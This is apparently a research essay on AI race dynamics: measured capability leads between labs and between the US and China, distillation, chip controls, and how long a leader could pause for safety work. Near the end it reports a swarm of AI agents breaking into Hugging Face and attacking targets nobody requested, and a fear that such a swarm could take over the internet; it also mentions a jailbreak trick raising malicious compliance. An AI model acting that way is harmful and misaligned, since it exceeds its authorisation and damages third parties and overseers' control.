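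Academics have been developing the game *Intelligence Rising* since 2019. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives as AI advances, and the organisers drew their lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the organisers found that technology companies generally end up in a race, emphasising safety to governments but often giving it a low priority internally. A government that relied on a company's own account would then have trouble telling whether the company was spending its lead on safety. The games also give reason to doubt that cutting off a rival's chips is a good way to lengthen a lead, because disruptions to semiconductor supply slowed progress without stopping it and made relations between countries less stable.

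These lessons are the facilitators' reflections on their own games, so they describe what tends to happen but not how often leaders slow down. Larsen has remarked that regimes for a long international pause often break down, which is a warning for *AI 2040* more than for a company that stops for a few months on its own.

RAND, an American research institute, has run a series of exercises called *Day After AGI*, in which players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the President on national security. They face a sudden crisis involving advanced AI, discuss options that their staff have prepared, and recommend a response. The format is well suited to studying how officials would respond to alarming but ambiguous evidence, which the President faces in the AI Futures Project's variant. One report in the series covers four runs of a single scenario, too few to estimate how often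 real officials would choose to slow down.

Players in any of these games also know that they won't lose their jobs, their shares or an election if they pause, and that they won't die if they race. The organisers have to decide beforehand how quickly the technology advances and how well the safety work goes, which a real leader would not know. Fernández Domingos and Han's online experiment had a known risk and real decisions that could be counted, but its players had far less to think about than a president or a chief executive.

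## How large leads are and how long they last

The organisers of a war game can tell players how far ahead they are, but a real leader has to estimate its lead. Outsiders must estimate it mostly from the models that companies release.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one tool for measuring leads. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, giving more weight to the benchmarks that are most informative about general ability. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Other estimates of the rate are about 15, so a one-point gap equals a little under a month of progress.

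### Among the leading American companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

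A model's time at the top can be shorter or longer than its company's lead. It can be shorter because a company sometimes beats its own record, as OpenAI did when o1 directly followed o1-mini on the list of record holders. But a rival may also have a better model for weeks before releasing it, in which case the company's lead ends before its model loses the top spot.

The gaps in score are small too. In September 2026 the best models of two leading American companies scored 167 and 165, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at 14 or 15 points a year. The scores are also uncertain. In May, Epoch AI published a score of 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a range from 155 to 166. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a two-point difference could still be noise.

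The order changed again in the autumn. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By 20 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) had announced that the new GPT-6.2 models put OpenAI in second place.

### Open models and Chinese models

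Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States.

To measure the first gap, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The open models were four months behind on average. A similar study of the period from 2023 to October 2025 found a gap of three months.

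The test for "not significantly better" was generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and an open model counted as matching the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

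The four- and six-month figures measure how long ago the leaders had what open models have now. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know how long its follower will take to reach the leader's current level, and the seven-month figure is closer to that. The two measures can differ a lot after a sudden jump. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an OpenAI model from only 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already nine points further ahead, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how quickly Z.ai could gain those nine points.

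The estimated gap in hacking skills is similar or somewhat longer. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short, narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it was level with Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in earlier tests of open-weight models, which suggests the gap has narrowed. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gave no figure in months. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

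Epoch AI compared the two countries overall and found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. That comparison appears to stop at the end of 2025, but later scores fit it. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in the May table, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight months behind.

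### Why released models can mislead

Anthropic has given outsiders an unusually close look at how its internal models differ from its public ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the METR report listed three recent unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Another unreleased model dates from 2022.

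A few days after the report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi explained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model was a variant of Model 3, and that the early version METR saw was better at AI research than the public one. So when customers first used Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had finished the underlying model about two months earlier and already had a stronger one.

Comparing released models gives the right gap between companies only if they all hold their models back for the same time. A company that waits two months longer than its rival will look two months further behind than it is, which is enough to reverse the order of the two American leaders in September. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low because the leading closed companies don't always release their most capable models.

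The measured size of a lead also depends on the choice of benchmarks. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* covers three versions of the Artificial Analysis index that came out within about a week in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on the first and 57 to 55 on the second, and both scored 53 on the third. The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had removed a test that the best models had nearly mastered and added tests of command-line work and office automation. Fable 5.1 was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra was better at software work in a terminal and at automating workflows. Which model was ahead therefore depended on the task, and a company thinking about automated AI research would care most about the skills that speed up research.

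Developers can also tune their models to do well on well-known tests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which suggests that their makers do more of this tuning. By one comparison, the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If that is right, an apparent gap of four months could be seven or eight.

### What a leader can know about its own margin

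A leader knows what its own unreleased systems can do and can test any model its rivals release, but it can't test their unreleased models. Comparing its best internal model with a rival's best public one therefore gives an upper bound on its lead.

Suppose a leader tests a rival's new model in October and finds it equal to the leader's best internal model from July. The leader appears to be three months ahead. But if the rival finished that model in August and has kept working at the same pace, it has made two more months of progress that outsiders can't see, and the real lead is about one month.

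The leader may also be unsure of its own speed. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave those answers very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's speed-up doesn't translate into the same speed-up for a company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers at both organizations had doubts about how to interpret the data.

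Outside evaluators working inside several companies could compare the companies' unreleased models and give each company a better idea of its position. However, the METR study covered only Anthropic, and companies have reasons not to disclose much. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot of the report, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the details might help others go faster. Sharing only the size of a lead in months would reveal much less, though Bostrom's worry about laggards that know their position would still apply.

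### How automated research could widen a lead or end it

A leader's advantage may grow by itself if its AI systems speed up its research. The METR report is the best evidence so far that such a speed-up has begun. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, though with little confidence.

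The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and the period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The starting point also matters a lot. Anthropic had earlier calculated that growth sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but by a factor of 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers can't check the METR estimate properly, because the redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Still, METR's estimate is well above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had predicted for 2026.

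Public scores show much less of this. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, looked on trend on the public index. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* allows a rougher check. GPT-5.2 had the second-highest score when OpenAI released it in December 2025. By late 2026 it had dropped to 44th, and the best score was 18 points above it. The top of the index had therefore gained slightly less than 18 points in about a year, compared with the earlier trend of 14. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when people count the unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

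If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, in a year it would gain almost eleven months on a rival that kept to the old pace. No such gap has appeared between released models. Google and OpenAI were both close behind in November. Either the gain is still confined to unreleased models, or Anthropic's rivals have sped up too. There is some evidence that OpenAI has sped up. Epoch AI found that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, merged very-high-effort work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

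If the followers' pace doubled as well, the gap of nearly seven months between open and closed models would shrink to less than three and a half. Followers might speed up suddenly, for example by discovering how the leader had accelerated its research, the possibility that worried McCandlish.

### Compared with the leads that plans assume

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is for a company that is one to twelve months ahead, and Plan C assumes a lead of two to nine months. The following table shows how much safety work each measured gap would allow. As in the earlier example, it assumes a full stop, two months reserved for after the handoff, and AI systems that do 80% of the work thirty times faster than people. The last column also assumes that followers are moving twice as fast by the time of the pause. The table counts the time a model stays at the top as a lead of the same length.

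| Measured gap | Length in months | Months' worth of safety work | If followers are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading American companies, September 2026 | under 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o1's stay at the top | about 3 | 4 | 0 |
| China behind the United States, smallest gap | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| China behind the United States, average gap | 7 | 22 | 7 |
| GPT-4's stay at the top | about 12 | 44 | 18 |
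| China behind the United States, largest gap | 14 | 53 | 22 |

On this evidence, a leading American company is less than two months ahead of its nearest American rival, which is at the bottom of the roadmap's range. The time reserved for the handoff would use up the whole lead, leaving none for other safety work. If the company instead used the whole lead before the handoff, it would still get only about seven months' worth of work done. The lead might be longer if one company's unreleased models have moved further ahead of the others', but the public evidence neither shows this nor rules it out.

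GPT-4's year-long lead would have been enough for Plan C, but it came when there were fewer strong competitors and systems were much less capable. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone will have such a lead when the roadmap calls for a pause.

The seven-month American lead over China is much closer to what the plans need. It is within the range for Plan C but short of the one to three years in Plan B. Even the widest gap on record, fourteen months, is shorter than Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. No single company could use all seven months on its own. If Anthropic stopped for that long, OpenAI and Google would pass it within weeks, so the American companies would have to slow down together, either by agreement or because their government required it.

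## What happens to followers when the leader slows down

If all the American companies stopped together, their lead over China would last about seven months at Chinese companies' current pace. But that pace depends partly on American work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

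ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis around December 2026 that compares AI followers to cyclists who draft, riding close behind the leader to meet less wind and keep up with far less effort. The author prefers "drafting" to "distillation", the usual word in this debate, because distillation is only one way a follower saves effort.

### How a follower drafts

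Language models first learn by imitating text from the internet. American companies then rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of reaching a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times, they now use more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A company can skip much of this trial and error through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. In one study, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 45.8% on a mathematics test, up from 14.6%, after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

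Chinese companies also do this with American models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba's campaign, according to ChinaTalk, involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. AI research is mostly software work, so copying these skills may also help a follower speed up its own research.

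Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. It found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industry, but that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

A follower can also save money by waiting. Frontier companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. Months later, suppliers often sell the same products more widely and much more cheaply. If two companies are otherwise identical, the one that waits and pays a tenth of the price gets the same result and can spend the savings elsewhere.

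AI methods spread even when nobody sells them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, staff who change employers, and teams that reconstruct a method from public information as ways this happens. Knowing that something is possible also helps rivals, because they then put more effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

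Stealing a model's weights saves the most effort, since the thief gets the finished system without training anything. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged in August 2026 that AI companies could not prevent well-resourced state-backed hackers from stealing weights. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

### How much of China's speed is borrowed

The estimate that ChinaTalk's author considers the best so far also comes from IFP. By the author's account, it starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP then estimated that distillation closes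 about half of this lead, or 6.5 months.

Subtracting one number from the other leaves 6.5 months, very close to the measured gap, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the measured gap fixes only the difference between the two numbers. The result would be the same if chips were worth 10 months and distillation 3.5, or 20 and 13.5. ChinaTalk's author calls the evidence on distillation useful but scarce, suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and adds about two months to the American lead for models that companies have built but not released.

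IFP's August report gives different figures. It says the United States has ten times China's computing power and a lead of about eight months, and that stopping distillation could add about seven more. The two sets of figures nearly agree on distillation but differ on chips. If distillation stopped, a tenfold advantage would give a 15-month lead on the August figures, while a sixteenfold advantage gives only 13 months on the others. Assuming every doubling of the advantage adds the same amount, each adds about 4.5 months on the August figures and 3.25 on the others. The August report attributes its distillation figure to "a US industry estimate", and the industry wants protection from distillation.

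Other estimates of how long a lead a chip advantage gives vary even more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that a fivefold advantage gives only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and the lead depends on how much one project can use. China could catch up or take the lead by concentrating its chips better.

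Some Chinese companies say they borrow less than Americans think. According to Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denied that they came from distillation. A related argument is that the shortage of chips has forced Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an advantage. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements, and Chinese discoveries reach American companies too.

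### How long a leader can stop

The earlier calculation of how much time a lead buys assumed that the follower never slows down. The following version is also simplified, but it drops that assumption. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, and the follower loses a share *d* of whatever speed the leader gives up. If *d* is 0.5 and the leader stops completely, the follower continues at half speed. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to three quarters. The gap closes at 1 − *d* times the rate it otherwise would, so the total delay the leader can afford rises from *L* to *L*/(1 − *d*). For a lead of six months:

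| Share of the leader's lost speed that the follower also loses | Total delay, in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 24 |

If *d* were 1, the follower would stop whenever the leader did, and the leader could wait as long as it liked.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the present lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies a *d* between one third and two thirds. ChinaTalk reports IFP figures of a 6.5-month lead, with drafting recovering half of what chips would give. Those figures imply a *d* of 0.5 and a delay of 13 months.

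A delay of that length would make a considerable difference to the plan. In the earlier example, the leader had a six-month lead, kept two months for after the handoff, and got about eighteen months' worth of safety work out of the other four. If the follower slowed by half as much as the leader, those four months would become eight, yielding about thirty-five months' worth of work. The delay would not help a company that paused alone, because its American rivals have their own chips and methods.

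The formula also treats *d* as constant, which may be wrong. Suppose that copying always brings the follower to the leader's level 6.5 months late. When the leader stops, everything the follower needs to copy already exists, so it catches up after 6.5 months, just as it would if it didn't depend on the leader. It then has nothing left to copy. If it would be 13 months behind using only its own chips and methods, it needs another 6.5 months before it can go further than the leader did.

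If the leader's current systems are already dangerous in careless hands, it has 6.5 months, until the follower catches up. If only stronger systems are dangerous, it has 13 months, until the follower can overtake it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to make the same distinction between catching up and overtaking. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly to avoid angering the White House and partly because copying Claude would keep closing the gap but make it hard to surpass Claude.

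The formula fails if a follower steals the leader's newest model during the pause, because the follower then catches up however long the lead was. The follower could also speed up on its own, for example if the Chinese government combined its companies' computing power while the Americans were waiting.

### Slower research and later releases

Like the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought have worked on how the United States might slow down. ChinaTalk's author acknowledges their work but thinks nobody had combined such plans with the estimates of drafting to ask what would happen to Chinese AI. The ChinaTalk analysis does so for two policies.

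One policy limits either the computing power companies can use for research or their use of AI to automate it. The author expects this to use up a sizable part of the American lead but not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up a large share of its chips therefore falls back less than one might expect.

ChinaTalk's version of the IFP figures makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. If each doubling of the advantage is worth 3.25 months, then:

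| Share of American computing power given up | Remaining advantage | Lead from chips, in months | Lead if drafting still recovers half, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Seven eighths | 2 times | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The lead would shrink to these levels gradually, because the companies would keep the models they had already built. The last column is correct only if drafting recovers half of any lead. If drafting were always worth 6.5 months, giving up three quarters of the computing power would eventually leave no lead.

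Some proposals go much further. One AI Futures Project option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for building more capable systems. A company that now uses half its computing power for development would have to cut that share to a tenth of its current level, and on the same conversion the lead from chips would fall to about two months. The proposal relies on the government relaxing the limits before China passes the United States, and the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down alone could gain a year or so at most.

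Another of its options would bar companies from using an AI system for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. This would slow the leader most when automated research was going fastest, which is when the authors most want a slowdown. They also like that the public would get each new model before the company's researchers could use it for that work. But unless the company kept them out, Chinese researchers might use an American model for AI research while its makers were not allowed to.

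ChinaTalk's other policy is a release delay so that companies can test each new model. Suppose drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies and American companies hold their models for an extra six. The Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two sides' best models may hardly change, and the author thinks it might even grow.

The formula *L*/(1 − *d*) doesn't apply to a release delay, because the leader hasn't slowed its research. A delay can protect or lengthen a lead, but it doesn't spend it. It gives testers more time before criminals or foreign governments can misuse a model. It does much less about a system that is dangerous inside the company, such as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Rivals would still get information from stolen weights and departing employees. The longer secrecy would also make restraint harder to sustain, as in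 Fudenberg and Koh's model.

ChinaTalk's author suggests that the two policies could work together. Slower research would reduce the lead, but later releases would recover some of it by reducing drafting. American companies would lose sales, though the author doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

### Making the lead longer

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. The measures might cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

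Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around defenses against copying. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through overseas intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection in programming, because customers can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Followers can check copied code by running it, so they can learn from the model's actions alone.

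Chips are the other main target. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says export controls have slowed China substantially but are not an absolute barrier. The controls can hold back an entire industry more easily than a single training run, so China can still produce some strong models. IFP says that America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Their advantage in usable computing power is only about tenfold, because China also buys some approved American chips, smuggles others, uses intermediaries to have chips made abroad, and rents computing power from foreign data centres.

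Feng reports that a US Commerce Department rule on certain overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026, and that some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, it would have a little over half its current computing power, and the American advantage would slightly less than double. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about three months to the American lead.

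The effect on individual companies could be larger. Z.ai (Zhipu) has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source told Reuters that the new rules could push it into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases might grow from about six months to more than a year. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of chips, and smaller companies might rent computing power through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that chip rules and defences against distillation together could widen the gap, now three to six months, to about nine months.

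Better security protects a lead of any size. RAND has described levels of protection for model weights, and IFP wants the government to build a data centre that meets one of the two highest. RAND estimates that a trial version would cost $37–50 million and a full one $277–345 million, far less than the companies spend on chips. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could even increase the lead. If American companies rush to build superhuman systems that they cannot protect, China may have the same systems almost immediately. If they built them a year later with better protection, their lead might look shorter, but they could keep it.

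Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stop chip smuggling, the use of overseas data centres and distillation. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States has that lead and uses the time to set rules for AI. In the other, China is only a few months behind, companies on both sides rush out models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

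The lower end of the range has better support than the upper. On the conversion above, a 12-month lead would need about thirteen times the follower's computing power, and a 24-month lead about 170 times. The study that Anthropic cites puts the American advantage at roughly eleven times if the government tightens its controls, while IFP thinks "well over 100x" is possible. IFP also mentions a best case of more than two years, but its eight months plus the seven from stopping distillation make only fifteen, so tighter chip controls would have to add at least nine more. The followers are also Anthropic's competitors, so it gains from rules that weaken them whether or not it ever slows down.

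Ending distillation may also lengthen a possible pause less than it lengthens the lead. With distillation, the American lead is 6.5 months and China would slow down by half as much as the Americans did, so the formula allows 13 months of delay. Without distillation, the lead would eventually be 13 months, but a follower that copied nothing would not slow down at all, so the delay would still be 13 months. The ban would help more if copying works with a fixed delay, because it would stop the follower from catching up after 6.5 months. Chip controls don't have this drawback, at least until they push China into making enough chips of its own.

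### Whether a longer lead would be used, or would be safer

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that policymakers act as though a larger lead is always better, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. Fear of China doesn't depend much on the measured gap, since people can always point to something else China does well.

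80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". That would follow if China's speed did not depend on America's. But if China slows by half as much as the United States does, each month of delay shortens the lead by only half a month. A government that wanted twelve months for safety work would then need a six-month lead, compared with twelve months if China did not slow at all. Stating the requirement this way would at least let the government know when the country had met it.

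Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also disputes the case for a long lead. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper that he considers unfounded. He points out that since at least 2017, people in his field have been predicting that transformative AI is two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, as electricity did, then the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, including the risk that China builds a chip industry that nobody can cut off. One of his readers replied that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI systems will start to improve themselves quickly. A plan to spend a lead is mostly meant for that possibility.

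Ding is also not convinced that a large American lead would be safer than a close race. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger, but that result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which followers gamble, would have supported him better.

His strongest point is that tighter chip controls will make it harder to work with China on safety, especially if checking compliance comes to depend on equipment inside the chips. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback. It is particularly serious for anyone who hopes, as the AI Futures Project does, that an American slowdown will grow into an agreement between the two countries. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the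 American lead is large.

### How China has responded

Chinese responses to American calls for a slowdown have been mostly suspicious. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in September 2026, he also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The state newspaper *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

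Commentators quoted in the *Global Times*, another state newspaper, saw it as containment. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeats their remarks. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought that talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet brought them an overwhelming lead. Chinese and Russian state media have obvious reasons to present American proposals this way, so the remarks are weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe in private. But a plan that slows American research while cutting off China's supply of chips does look much like what Ma describes, and its supporters cannot easily prove otherwise until American companies slow down.

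Chinese officials also reject the American account of distillation. When American officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times. A memo from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic also used its accusations against Chinese companies to argue for chip controls.

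Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. In a speech at a large AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the speech and a Reuters report that regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced models.

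Beijing has slowed its companies down before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said on the ChinaTalk podcast that after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese developers held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and approved the first systems. He added that companies still have to run a series of tests before each release, mostly to check what their models say about politics and social issues. The government therefore has the means to hold back a dangerous model, though it has so far used them mainly for censorship.

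Chinese AI companies do less about catastrophic risks than American ones. According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese companies caught up during an American pause, their systems would probably be less safe than the ones the Americans had paused to check.

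Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could make Beijing reconsider its support for publishing model weights. But judging by how China handled COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off and not share what had happened. The Americans would then know less about their follower just when they most needed to judge how much of their lead was left.

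## What AI companies have promised and done

Chinese critics doubt that American AI companies asking others to slow down would do so themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had both made written promises about slowing down before those critics spoke, and in 2026 both stopped some of their work or withheld finished models from customers. Most of these delays followed a security failure or a model that misbehaved in tests, and only one closely resembles spending a lead on safety work.

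### The promises

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but it suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

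OpenAI's promise covers what it would do as a follower. If the leader's nearest rival stops competing and helps, the leader only has to stay ahead of the next company, so its lead can grow without anyone speeding up. In the terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI was declaring low enmity towards careful rivals. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify. In November 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google for the top of the rankings. If it had stepped aside for one of them, that company would have gained little time unless the other had also stepped aside.

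Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its systems become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

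The new policy follows the same reasoning as the strategy of spending a lead, but Anthropic has to judge how far ahead it is. It can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it can always find an honest reason to think that its lead is smaller than it looks. By the public scores from September, the leading American company was less than two months ahead of the next. If a lead that small doesn't count as significant, a company could keep this promise for years without having to slow down.

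In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more than the policy required, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

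Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Employees of AI companies had already used the phrase as the title of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July.

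Amodei's reason for slowing down now resembles Bostrom's argument for a late pause. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought developers would have had little use for the time, because the models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology on bacteria. Current models are a much better subject, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

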